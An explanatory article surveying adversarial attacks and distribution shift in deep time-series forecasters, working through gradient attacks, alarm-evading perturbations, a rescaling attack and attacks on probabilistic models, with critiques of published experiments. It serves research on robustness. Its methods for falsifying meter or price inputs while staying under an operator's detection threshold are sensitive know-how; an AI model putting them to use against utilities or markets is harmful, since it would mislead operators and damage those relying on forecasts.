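# Adversarial attacks and distribution shift in deep forecasting models

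## How deep forecasters work and the ways they can be made to fail

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, retailers forecast sales, and weather services forecast the state of the atmosphere. The older tools are statistical formulas with a few adjustable parameters, such as moving averages and exponential smoothing. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the neural networks that now compete with these tools and often beat them, especially where data are plentiful and relationships are nonlinear. As with image classifiers, a small deliberate change to the input can greatly alter these networks' output. They also go wrong without an attacker, when a sensor sticks or when conditions stop resembling the training data.

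### From a week of readings to a day of forecasts

A forecaster is a trained model that maps past values of one or more series to predicted future values. Its context window is the stretch of past values it takes as input, and its horizon is the number of steps it predicts. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) used the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers, a data set that has since become a standard test case, with a context window of 168 hours (one week) and a horizon of 24 hours. At the end of Sunday, such a forecaster takes the week's 168 meter readings, together with calendar facts known in advance (the hour and the day of the week), and outputs 24 numbers, one for each hour of Monday. In symbols, ŷ = f(x), where x has 168 entries and ŷ has 24.

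Engineers make training examples from the same kind of record by sliding a window along it and pairing each 168-hour stretch with the 24 hours that followed. They then adjust the network's weights to shrink the gap between forecast and outcome. Salinas and colleagues drew half a million such examples from the electricity data and trained one network for all 370 customers.

### Model families

Recurrent networks process the readings in order, each hour combining the newest reading with a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises everything earlier. They pass the updated state on to the next hour. Transformers instead use attention, a mechanism that lets positions in the window draw on one another directly. Most recent transformers first cut the series into patches, short runs of consecutive readings that the network handles as single units. State-space models also keep a running state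 s, but they update it with each reading x by a learned linear rule, roughly s(t) = A·s(t−1) + B·x(t), so long windows take little computation to process. Their nonlinearity comes from stacking layers.

Any of these can produce one number per future hour. A probabilistic forecaster instead outputs a distribution over futures, usually as samples. DeepAR, the model of Salinas and colleagues, is the classic probabilistic autoregressive design. Its recurrent network computes the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for the next hour, draws one value from that curve, feeds the value back in as though it were a real reading, and repeats until it has covered all 24 hours. Each run gives one possible Monday, and the team drew 200 of them to measure the spread. An autoregressive forecaster feeds its predictions back in as input, so an error in the first hour can distort the rest.

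A diffusion forecaster turns random noise into a predicted state over many small denoising steps. Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach to forecasting in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. In their model, TimeGrad, a recurrent network summarises the past, and the denoising procedure uses that summary to generate the next value. TimeGrad predicts one time step at a time, so errors accumulate over long horizons, whereas a later model, CSDI, generates the whole horizon at once (*Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion*, 2025).

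Pretrained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, learn from many kinds of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Mistral's *Timestral* (2026) is a family of four such models with between 5 and 209 million parameters. The largest set a new state of the art on three public benchmarks. Mistral pretrained Timestral on synthetic series alone before adding real ones. It predicts up to 1,024 steps in a single pass, without feeding its predictions back in as input. For each step it outputs quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven other recent pretrained forecasters and found Google's TimesFM 3.0 the most accurate overall.

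The *Timestral* report also describes such a model's training data as a prior, a set of processes that the model treats as possible. The model infers from the context window which of those processes are likely and averages over their continuations. If the training series contained too little unpredictable variation, the forecasts are overconfident.

### Measuring error

Suppose a customer uses 50, 60 and 55 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in three successive hours, and the forecast was 48, 65 and 55. The absolute errors are 2, 5 and 0 kWh. Mean absolute error is their average, 7/3, or about 2.3 kWh. Mean squared error is the average of their squares, (4 + 25 + 0)/3, or about 9.7, most of which comes from the second hour. An attack that ruins the forecast for one hour in 24 therefore looks worse in squared error than in absolute error. Dividing total absolute error by total consumption makes errors comparable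 across customers of different sizes. By that measure, DeepAR's clean error, meaning its error on unaltered data, was 0.07 on the electricity data, or 7% of consumption.

Scoring a distribution takes more care, because a forecaster should earn credit for admitting doubt when doubt is warranted. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast consists of three equally likely samples, 54, 60 and 66, and the outcome is 63, the average distance from the samples to the outcome is (9 + 3 + 3)/3 = 5. The average distance between two draws is 48/9, half of which is 2.67, so the score is 2.33. A forecast of exactly 60 would score 3, which is worse. If the outcome had been 60, that forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the three-sample forecast 1.33.

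Forecasters that output quantiles can be scored with the quantile loss, which is closely related to this score. For the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the outcome is above the predicted level and 0.1 per unit when it is below. The GIFT-Eval benchmark averages these losses and divides by the score of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the last cycle, so a result of 1 means the model did no better than that forecast. *Chronicle* (2026), a model trained on both text and time series, reached 0.690 on this probabilistic measure but only 0.978 on the corresponding point measure, barely better than the naive forecast.

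Attack studies mostly report how much error rises relative to clean error, which can mislead when the clean error is small. A model whose error rises from 0.1 to 1 has a 900% increase but may still be excellent. The result also depends on which time steps are counted. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) reports increases of up to 2.42 times on household power data, but this figure covers only the attacked time steps, which were fewer than one in ten.

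### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define one for pretrained forecasters in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, and most other work on attacks can be described in the same terms.

An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast wrong in any way, while a targeted attack tries to steer it to a chosen outcome. Zhang and colleagues built their targets from the model's own forecast by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift, or shifting a few hours. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) used the 168-hour electricity set-up and tried to push the prediction for the eighteenth hour up or down by 50%. A utility acting on such a forecast would buy far too much or far too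 little power.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each reading influences the forecast. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Some black-box attackers compute the change to the input using a substitute model of their own and hope that it transfers to the target model.

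An attacker's capability is which readings they can change and by how much. The adversarial perturbation δ is the change added to the window, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. Zhang and colleagues also limit the fraction r of time steps that the attacker may change. With r = 0.25 in the electricity example, the attacker controls 42 of the 168 hours, by default the most recent ones.

Values of ε from different papers are rarely comparable. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) sets ε = 0.1, which allows each reading to change by up to 10%, so 50 kWh may become anything from 45 to 55. Dang-Nhu and colleagues use ε to limit the perturbation as a whole, so ε = 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price or 0.16% to each of a hundred. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the window. Variance has squared units,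 so under their formula as printed, the permitted change depends on whether the readings are in watts or kilowatts.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers an attacker who makes such changes by corrupting a meter at the edge of a virtual power plant, a group of small energy producers and consumers that trades as one. The false readings bias a local forecast, and the plant then makes the wrong market decision. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the model but has only recent data, and who must decide whether to alter each reading as it arrives. An attacker with access to the training data can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern later triggers.

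### Chosen perturbations, unfamiliar inputs and changed processes

People use the word "robustness" for resistance to three different problems. In the first, a customer has an ordinary week, but someone slightly alters a few demand readings before they reach the forecaster, choosing the changes for their effect on the forecast. The customer's true demand is unaffected.

A context window can also be unlike anything in the training data. A frozen meter may repeat one value for thirty hours. This is a structured fault, a data error that follows a pattern over time or across channels. Or the readings may be correct but come from an unusual customer, such as a factory among households. An attacker who doesn't need to be subtle can also create an unfamiliar window on purpose. A single bad reading can distort the rest of the window. DeepAR divides every input by one plus the window's average, so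 in a window that averages 2 kWh, one false reading of 338 kWh raises the divisor from 3 to 5 and shrinks the other 167 inputs by 40%.

A forecaster can also fail because the process that generates the data changes. After a household buys an electric car, for example, the same pattern of readings over a week is followed by different electricity use on Monday. The readings are accurate and each input window may look normal, but the relationship the model learned between past and future no longer holds. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it includes both changed processes and unfamiliar inputs.

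Three kinds of failure differ in how they relate to the training distribution, p(x)·p(y|x), where p(x) is the probability of an input window and p(y|x) is the probability of a future given that window. In an adversarial attack, both factors stay the same, but the forecaster receives x + δ instead of x, where δ is a perturbation the attacker chose. An unfamiliar input is an x to which p(x) gave almost no weight. When the underlying process changes, p(y|x) changes. These failures need different remedies. Training on new data will eventually correct the forecasts for a customer who has bought an electric car, but it will do little against someone tampering with the meter. A check for unusual windows may catch a frozen meter but miss the change in demand caused by the car.

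Market manipulation does not fit neatly into this scheme. Dang-Nhu and colleagues consider a trader who buys and sells a stock to move its price and mislead forecasting models, keeping the movement small to save money and avoid notice. This is a chosen perturbation, except that the altered prices are real. People traded at them, so no data feed was falsified and there is no true record to restore. Other traders will also react, which changes the future that the model is trying to predict. In their experiment, they altered past prices but held later ones fixed. This makes the problem tractable, but it removes the market's reaction, which is what makes manipulation a hard case. The financial losses they computed are therefore better read as a measure of the model's sensitivity than as an estimate of what a manipulator could earn.

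### How forecasting differs from image classification

Researchers adapted most attacks on forecasters from attacks on image classifiers. The attacker of a classifier looks for the smallest change δ to the input x such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong class. A forecast has no class boundary to cross, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fre-CW*, so the attacker instead minimises the distance between f(x + δ) and a target forecast t, while keeping ‖δ‖ within a fixed limit ε. Success is then a matter of degree, and any "success rate" for an attack on a forecaster depends on a chosen threshold, such as an underestimate of at least 20%.

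The correct answer for a forecast, unlike the label of a photograph, is also unknown at the time of the attack. Nobody knows Monday's demand on Sunday night. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their untargeted attacker push the forecast away from the model's own unperturbed prediction, which can make the forecast more accurate. If the model predicted 60 and the outcome will be 66, an attack that raises the forecast to 70 reduces the error from 6 to 4. The delay also means that a bad forecast may guide a day's purchases before the operator can check it. The correct answer then becomes available without extra labelling work, which seldom happens with images.

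Successive context windows overlap, so if the forecaster runs every hour, one meter reading appears in 168 of them. An image attack computes a new perturbation for every input. Applied unchanged to a series, it would give the same reading different values in different windows, such as 52 in one and 47 in the next. Su and colleagues prevent this by allowing one alteration per reading, shared by all the windows that contain it. On data from electricity transformers, with 96 hours of input and a 96-hour forecast, their method raised the mean squared error of four networks by 10.9% on average, against 4.6% for PGD under the same rule. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they adapted the older attacks to the rule by picking at random among the conflicting alterations. Their method also uses data that a live attacker would not have, because it sums over every window that contains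 a reading, including windows that run days past it, and scores forecasts against the true outcome.

Finally, people cannot judge by eye whether a time series looks altered. For images, experiments can tie ε to perception. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a study in which 330 people each looked at 50 pictures and said which ones had been tampered with. The nearest equivalent for time series is in *TSFool* (2022), where 65 volunteers compared altered series with typical examples of two classes and said which class they resembled more. That study is weaker because it does not test whether anyone would notice the alteration. A load curve shows no recognizable object, and a 10% change in one hour of one customer's consumption is not unusual. Software may detect alterations better than people do. Feng and colleagues note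 that series have few dimensions and often a regular rhythm, which a careless perturbation breaks.

Some researchers define stealth relative to a detector. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) counts an attack as stealthy if the operator's alarm goes off no more often than it does on normal data. The paper makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows both the forecaster and the alarm. The attacker then seeks the largest forecasting error possible without raising the alarm rate.

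## Gradient attacks on the input history

White-box attacks use the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the input, which gives how strongly the error would respond to a small change in each reading. Training relies on the same calculation to adjust the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the readings.

### From an objective to a procedure

Let L(f(x + δ), y) be the error of the forecast, such as the mean squared error against the outcome y. The untargeted attacker's problem is to

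maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

A targeted attacker minimises L(f(x + δ), t) for a chosen forecast t under the same limits. For a neural network, neither problem has a closed-form solution. The crudest approximation treats the error near x as a straight-line function of the readings, so that it changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for reading i. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, which gives

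δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this rule as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs only one gradient computation. The rule gives an exact solution if the forecaster is linear and the attacker wants to push one prediction in a given direction. Otherwise, the gradient may change once the attack alters the readings.

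PGD therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any reading outside the budget back to its edge. For example, if a reading is 50 kWh, the budget is 5, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the reading goes to 52, 54 and then 56, which the projection cuts to 55. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's overall length to ε, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection scales any longer perturbation down to that length. The gradient is harder to compute for forecasters that output samples. Attackers without the weights must estimate it from queries or use another model's gradient.

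PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In forecasting, this helps when the attacker measures error against the model's own clean forecast. That error has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so the gradient there is also zero and the one-step method, which starts at that point, leaves the input unchanged.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final errors clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture depends on running PGD well, and Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a fixed step size can leave PGD stuck at a poor solution. They retested more than 50 image classifiers with four attacks, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size.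 In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported.

### Why chosen changes outweigh random ones

In a simple example, a forecaster predicts one value as a weighted sum of 100 past readings, where 60 of the weights are 0.05 and 40 are −0.05. An attacker can change each reading by at most 1. If the attacker raises the readings with positive weights by 1 and lowers the others by 1, each change adds 0.05 to the forecast, which rises by 100 × 0.05 = 5 in total.

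A meter that reads 1 too high throughout shifts the forecast by only (60 − 40) × 0.05 = 1, because most of the contributions cancel. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the forecast by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. For example, the noise could add +1 or −1 to each reading with equal probability, which stays within the attacker's budget. The probability that this noise matches the attacker's perturbation is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

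With n weights of size w, the chosen shift is n·w and the typical random shift is √n·w, so the ratio between them is √n. For a window of 400 readings and weights of 0.05, the shifts are 20 and 1. But a forecaster with a longer window may well spread its weight more thinly. If the 400 weights shrink to 0.0125, the shifts are 5 and 0.25. The ratio is still 20, so a forecaster's tolerance of noise becomes a poorer guide to its tolerance of attack as the window grows.

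A longer input window does not necessarily make the attacked forecast worse. Su and colleagues lengthened the window of a recurrent network from 48 to 120 readings and found lower error under every attack they tried. However, they measured total error after the attack, so the lower error may partly reflect better clean forecasts.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to explain why image classifiers fail. In their simplest demonstration, the sign method raised the error of a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The argument is doubtful as an account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the line from an image to its attacked version than in random directions. If a forecaster behaves the same way, the linear example is a reason to expect a large gap between the effects of an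 attack and those of noise, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that gap.

### How feedback carries a change forward

The simplest autoregressive forecaster is x(t+1) = φ·x(t). If the attacker adds 1 to the last reading, the prediction h steps ahead moves by φ^h. With φ = 0.9, the change shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps. With φ = 1.05, it grows to 1.63.

For a nonlinear forecaster, the Lipschitz constant L takes the place of φ. It is the largest factor by which a single step can magnify the difference between two inputs. *SJEPA* (2026) gives the general bound for L ≠ 1:

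e(h) ≤ L^h · e(0) + d · (L^h − 1)/(L − 1)

Here e(0) is the error in the starting value and d is the model's largest possible error in one step. The second term covers the model's own errors, which feedback also magnifies. With L = 1.05 and d = 0.1, this term reaches 1.26 after ten steps. Comparing an attacked forecast with the same model's clean forecast removes it, leaving only L^h · e(0).

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) points out that a forecaster predicting the tenth step directly has no feedback to magnify changes to its input. Such a forecaster can still be vulnerable to tampering. If the series obeys x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t), an accurate direct forecaster must learn x(t+10) = 1.63·x(t), so adding 1 to the last reading moves the forecast by 1.63. Direct prediction removes only the amplification that the model's feedback would add to that of the real process.

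With several interacting variables, a change can grow for a while even in a system that is stable in the long run. Let a(t+1) = 0.9·a(t) + b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.9·b(t). Adding 1 to b changes a by h · 0.9^(h−1) after h steps, which climbs to 3.9 around the tenth step and falls to 0.3 by the fiftieth. In *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, Pervez and Locatello (2026) identify this effect as a cause of drift in neural simulators of physical systems. It also matters for a single series, because a forecaster that reads several past values treats each as a variable. A stability check based on long-run behaviour could therefore miss an attack whose damage occurs within a day's horizon.

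### One reading, many windows

In the linear example, the best change to a reading depends on the sign of its weight, which depends on the reading's position in the window. An hour later, the same reading is one place further back, where the weight may have the opposite sign. This is why perturbations computed separately for overlapping windows conflict.

The example also shows how much an attacker can lose by having to give each reading the same value in every window. Suppose the attacker wants every forecast to be as high as possible. Over 100 successive windows, a reading occupies each position once, so raising it by 1 adds 60 × 0.05 − 40 × 0.05 = 1 to the forecasts in total. The best consistent attack is to raise every reading by 1, as a miscalibrated meter might. This lifts each forecast by 1, whereas perturbing each window separately would lift it by 5. An attacker who wants errors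 in either direction may do better, depending on the order of the weights.

Su and colleagues search for a single alteration to each reading over repeated rounds. In each round, they compute every window's gradient and add up the gradients that belong to the same timestamp, as many as 96. They smooth this sum with sums from earlier rounds, raise or lower the reading according to the sign of the result, and clip the change to keep it within the budget. The method raised mean squared error by an average of 25.7% on electricity consumption data and 9.5% on road traffic data.

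To measure how much the consistency requirement weakens an attack, Su and colleagues removed it and attacked TimesNet, a convolutional network, on the traffic data. Gradient attacks that could alter each overlapping window separately raised its error by 60% to 105%, while the consistent attack raised it by 15.5%. This is one network and one data set, but if the result is typical, experiments that ignore the overlap overstate the damage from a falsified record by a factor of roughly four to seven. The unrestricted perturbations had almost no effect on three other networks, changing the average error by between −1% and +0.2%.

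Their comparison with PGD needs a correction. PGD did worse than the one-step sign method in every white-box test under the consistency rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such experiments, treats an iterative attack doing worse than a one-step attack as a warning sign. PGD's settings probably explain the result. It shifted each reading by a random amount between −ε and +ε, then took ten steps of ε/10, so a reading shifted by ε in the wrong direction could only get back to its original value. For a linear forecaster, this uses three quarters of the allowed perturbation on average. PGD's 4.6% on the electricity transformer data is almost exactly three quarters of the sign method's 6.1%. It would be fairer to compare the new method's 10.9% with the 6.4% from a momentum version of the sign method.

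An attacker working in real time has even less freedom, because earlier readings are already recorded. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' attacker chooses which steps to alter by the width of the model's prediction interval. They describe the chosen steps as those where the model is most confident, but their rule selects steps where the interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones, and a wide interval indicates uncertainty. Forecasts from clean inputs also tend to be worse at such steps, so the attack may not account for all of the large errors they measured there.

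### A budget set by an alarm

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, by Sribalaji Anand and George Pappas, derives the limit on the attacker's changes from the operator's alarm, rather than using an arbitrary limit such as 10% per reading.

Anand and Pappas used SpaceTime, a state-space model from *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023), as their forecaster. An encoder processes the input window and a decoder produces the forecast. The decoder also predicts its own next inputs, so it can forecast over any horizon. They trained the model on one customer's hourly electricity use, with a window of 84 hours and a horizon of 12, and its average error was 6.5%.

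The alarm compares each incoming reading with the average of the earlier forecasts for that hour and goes off when a measure of the mismatch exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, so the rate of false alarms the operator will tolerate determines how large a mismatch an attacker can cause without being detected. One version uses the size of the forecast error and gave two or three false alarms a year. The other uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the data to two numbers and tries to rebuild the data from them, and goes off when the reconstruction is poor. It gave four or five false alarms a month.

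This budget doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. If the encoder has what control engineers call an unstable zero, an attacker can drive the model's internal state to enormous values while barely changing the encoder's output, and therefore the alarm signal. A simplified model trained on a noisy sine wave had an unstable zero.

Anand and Pappas search for attacks by starting from the true window and taking fixed-length steps along the gradient. When a step would set off the alarm, they discard it and stop. They call this projected gradient descent (PGD), but it has no projection. With projection, the search would continue along the edge of the permitted region to look for a more damaging attack. Their procedure also allows no alarms, although their definition of stealth permits as many as normal data would produce. A stealthy attacker could therefore probably do more damage than they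 report.

### What makes a state-space forecaster sensitive

For the theory they strip SpaceTime down to one encoder layer and one decoder layer without nonlinearities. The forecast is then a matrix times the window, ŷ = Hx. The worst perturbation of length 1 moves it by exactly σ(H), the largest singular value of H, and standard linear algebra finds that perturbation without any iteration. They bound the number from both sides:

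‖H‖₁/√h ≤ σ(H) ≤ √ℓ · ‖H‖₁

Here ℓ is the window length and h the horizon. ‖H‖₁ is the largest effect of a unit change in any one reading, added up over the whole forecast. With ℓ = 84 and h = 12, the upper bound is 32 times the lower, so the bounds are of little use for estimating damage. Their value lies in what H is made of. Its entry for forecast step i and reading j is

H(i, j) = C̄ · (Ā + B̄K̄)^i · Σₖ Ā^(ℓ−1−k) · B̄ · C · A^(k−j) · B

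where k runs from j to the end of the window. Read from right to left, the formula follows reading j through the network. The encoder matrix A carries its effect forward for k − j hours, the decoder matrix Ā carries it to the end of the window, and the feedback matrix Ā + B̄K̄ carries it i steps into the forecast.

The spectral radius of each matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) has the same role as φ in the one-variable example. The error bound grows exponentially with the window length if A or Ā has a spectral radius above 1, and with the horizon if the feedback matrix does. The bound also increases with the number of state variables in the decoder, which enters the bound as a square root.

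The experiments support some of these claims better than others. On the sine wave, error under attack rose with the horizon while the feedback matrix had a spectral radius close to 1, as expected. Error also rose with the length of the window, but the encoder's spectral radius in that run was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot have been the cause. Enlarging the decoder from two state variables to six raised the error by only 2%, from 4.04 to 4.11, whereas scaling with the square root of the number of state variables would allow a 73% increase.

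### The gain from training on attacks

Anand and Pappas then fine-tuned the forecaster on attacked windows paired with the correct outcomes, a basic form of adversarial training. Their headline gain of up to 10% comes from comparing two models that both had this training. The first was trained on attacks limited by the autoencoder alarm, and the second on attacks with a conventional limit on the input. Under attack, the first had a mean absolute error of 225 and the second 154. But the first faced a much larger perturbation, so they divided each error by the size of the perturbation, which gave 0.35 for the first model and 0.39 for the second. This comparison is fair only if error grows in proportion to the perturbation, which they do not establish.

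Tests on three other data sets compare the forecaster before and after fine-tuning, with perturbations of equal size. Error under attack fell by 5% for San Francisco traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for US births. Much of this reduction is ordinary improvement from extra training. On the river data, the clean error fell from 10.62 to 7.35 and the attacked error from 12.06 to 10.10, so the attack added 1.44 before fine-tuning and 2.75 after it. Only the traffic model became clearly less sensitive to the attack.

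### An attack without gradients

Their last attack needs no access to the model. The attacker multiplies every reading in the input window by the same factor, assuming the forecast will scale with it. Suppose the next 12 hours of true demand have a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 1,000, and an alarm goes off when the norm of the forecast error exceeds 310. Multiplying the readings by 1.3 should make the forecast 30% too high, giving an error of about 300, just below the threshold. The calculation uses the true future values, so an attacker in real time would have to use their own forecast instead.

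Anand and Pappas report that this attack causes at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. These are their mean absolute errors on the three additional data sets:

| Data | Clean | Gradient attack | Rescaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The gradient attack is a weak baseline for judging the rescaling attack. It raised the error by 0.1% on the births data and lowered it on the river data. Every step has the same length, regardless of the gradient's steepness. In the electricity experiment the smaller step was 10⁻⁵, so even a thousand steps would have moved the window by at most 0.01, while the alarm threshold was 400. The rescaling attack's errors on the electricity data fell within the range covered by gradient attacks with steps of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², so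 its advantage depends on choosing the smaller step for the gradient attack.

According to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacks without gradients should almost always do worse than attacks with them. When they do better, the model's gradients may be masked, or the gradient attack may not have converged. SpaceTime is a smooth function, so the second explanation is much more likely. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise advises checking that an attack has converged and that its step size suits the model. An attacker with the weights could also start from the rescaled window and use gradients to increase the forecast error, so a properly run gradient attack should do at least as well as rescaling alone.

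The rescaling attack still takes little compute and is very damaging on two of the three data sets. Much of the damage is due to lenient alarm thresholds, because the attack is designed to produce an error just below the threshold. The river result doesn't fit this design, since a mean absolute error of 12.43 over 12 steps implies an error norm of at least 43 on average, and the threshold was 10.

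Anand and Pappas attribute the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour that also makes state-space models accurate. The problem seems to extend to other designs, because any good forecaster should predict about 30% more for Monday if a customer's readings really had been 30% higher all week.

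## Attacks on models that forecast a distribution

A gradient attack needs an output that changes smoothly with the input. DeepAR draws random values on each run, so the same week of readings produces different forecasts. The average over all possible runs, such as the expected demand at 6 p.m., does change smoothly. No formula gives that average, because each hour's bell curve depends on the values drawn for earlier hours, and after several hours the distribution has no simple shape. Users estimate the average from a few hundred runs. An attacker must also estimate how the average changes when a reading changes, which means differentiating through the sampling.

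### An objective for a random forecast

Dang-Nhu and colleagues developed the first such attack on autoregressive forecasters. Their attacker chooses a statistic χ(y), any number that can be computed from a sampled future y. It could be the demand in the eighteenth hour, a stock's return over ten days or the payoff of an option. The attack is then to

minimise φ(E[χ(y)], t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where E averages over futures sampled from the altered window x + δ, t is the target and φ measures the distance between them.

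The hard limit makes this difficult to solve, so they minimise ‖δ‖ + c·φ(E[χ(y)], t) instead. A larger c brings the forecast closer to the target but makes the perturbation larger. They repeat the search for 9 values of c on stock prices and 18 on electricity data, then keep the best result within the limit. Each search takes 1,000 gradient steps with 50 sampled futures per step, so attacking one electricity window uses about 900,000 sampled days. A batch of 256 windows took three hours on one graphics card.

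### Two estimates of the same gradient

The score-function estimator rewrites the gradient as an average that the attacker can sample:

∇E[χ(y)] = E[χ(y) · ∇log q(y | x + δ)]

Here q is the probability density that the forecaster assigns to the future y. The attacker samples futures, computes how a change in each reading would alter the log-probability of each future, and averages the results, weighted by χ(y). This does not require the derivative of χ.

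The reparametrised estimator separates the randomness from the input. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a draw is

y = μ + ησ,

where η comes from a standard normal distribution that does not depend on the readings. If the attacker holds η fixed, y becomes an ordinary differentiable function of the input, and

∇E[χ(y)] = E[χ′(y) · (∇μ + η∇σ)].

For a 24-hour forecast, the attacker fixes 24 values of η and differentiates through the whole path, including the values fed back as input.

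Suppose a forecaster predicts a single hour with μ = 60 kWh and σ = 3, and raising the last reading by 1 raises μ by 1 and leaves σ alone. The gradient of expected demand is then exactly 1. The reparametrised estimator gives 1 for every draw. For the score-function estimator, the derivative of the log-density is η/σ, so one draw gives

(60 + 3η) · η/3 = 20η + η².

This also averages 1, because η² averages 1 and η averages 0. But a draw of η = 1 gives 21 and a draw of η = −1 gives −19. With 50 draws, the standard error is 2.8 and the estimate has the wrong sign about 36% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 40,000 draws. If σ also rose by 0.1 with the reading, the reparametrised estimator would become slightly noisy, with a standard error of 0.014 for 50 draws.

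Most of the score-function noise in this example comes from the constant 60. Subtracting a constant from χ leaves the true gradient unchanged, and subtracting 60 here reduces the estimate to η², with a standard error of 0.2. Dang-Nhu and colleagues do not include this correction in their formula, so their electricity experiment may understate how well the score-function method can perform. The correction would matter little in their stock experiments, where the statistic is a return and already close to zero.

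Reparametrisation suits normal distributions and others defined by a location and a scale, but mixtures of them are harder to handle. It fails when χ is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a price reaches a set level within ten days. The derivative of χ is then zero almost everywhere, so the estimated gradient is zero too.

### Stock prices and electricity demand

Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000. Each network took 241 prices as input and forecast the next ten. The researchers trained on three years at a time and attacked forecasts for the fourth, which gave eight test years from 1993 to 2000.

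A perturbation is measured by its relative size, ‖δ‖ = √Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)², where δᵢ is the change to price xᵢ. A budget of 0.016 is enough to change one price by 1.6%, or all 241 daily prices by about 0.1% each, which is five cents on a $50 share.

In the first test, the model labelled a stock "buy" or "sell" if a 95% confidence interval for its expected ten-day return lay entirely above or below a threshold, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attacker tried to change the other labels to "sell" and, in separate attacks, to "buy". With a budget of 0.1, the reparametrised attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. Its success rate stayed at roughly 80% when the forecast was conditional on an assumed price for the tenth day. The confidence interval measures the sampling error of the average across sampled futures and shrinks as the user draws more of them, so the "uncertain" label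 indicates little about how widely those futures vary.

The second test simulated a trading strategy that buys the ten stocks with the highest predicted returns and bets against the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it gained almost 1% over ten days. An attack with a budget of 0.016 turned the gain into a loss. The attacker could alter every past price of every stock, while the true later prices stayed the same. The attacker also needed to know those later prices, because the target for each stock was its actual return, reversed around the threshold and scaled down to a tenth. Someone who knew them could make money more easily without attacking the model. The scaling factor suggests that such a small attack worked because the model's predicted returns varied far less than real ones, so small changes could reorder the ranking.

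For electricity, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked an existing DeepAR model trained on 370 customers, using 2,590 test windows. With a budget of 1.0, the reparametrised attack lowered the forecast for the eighteenth hour by at least 20% in 70% of windows. The target was a 50% reduction. This budget is much larger than 0.016, but spread evenly over 168 readings it allows a change of 7.7% to each, which is less than the 10% that Su and colleagues allow. Raising the forecast was harder. With a budget of 0.8, the median increase was about 15%, compared with a median decrease of 20%, a difference that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute to the data.

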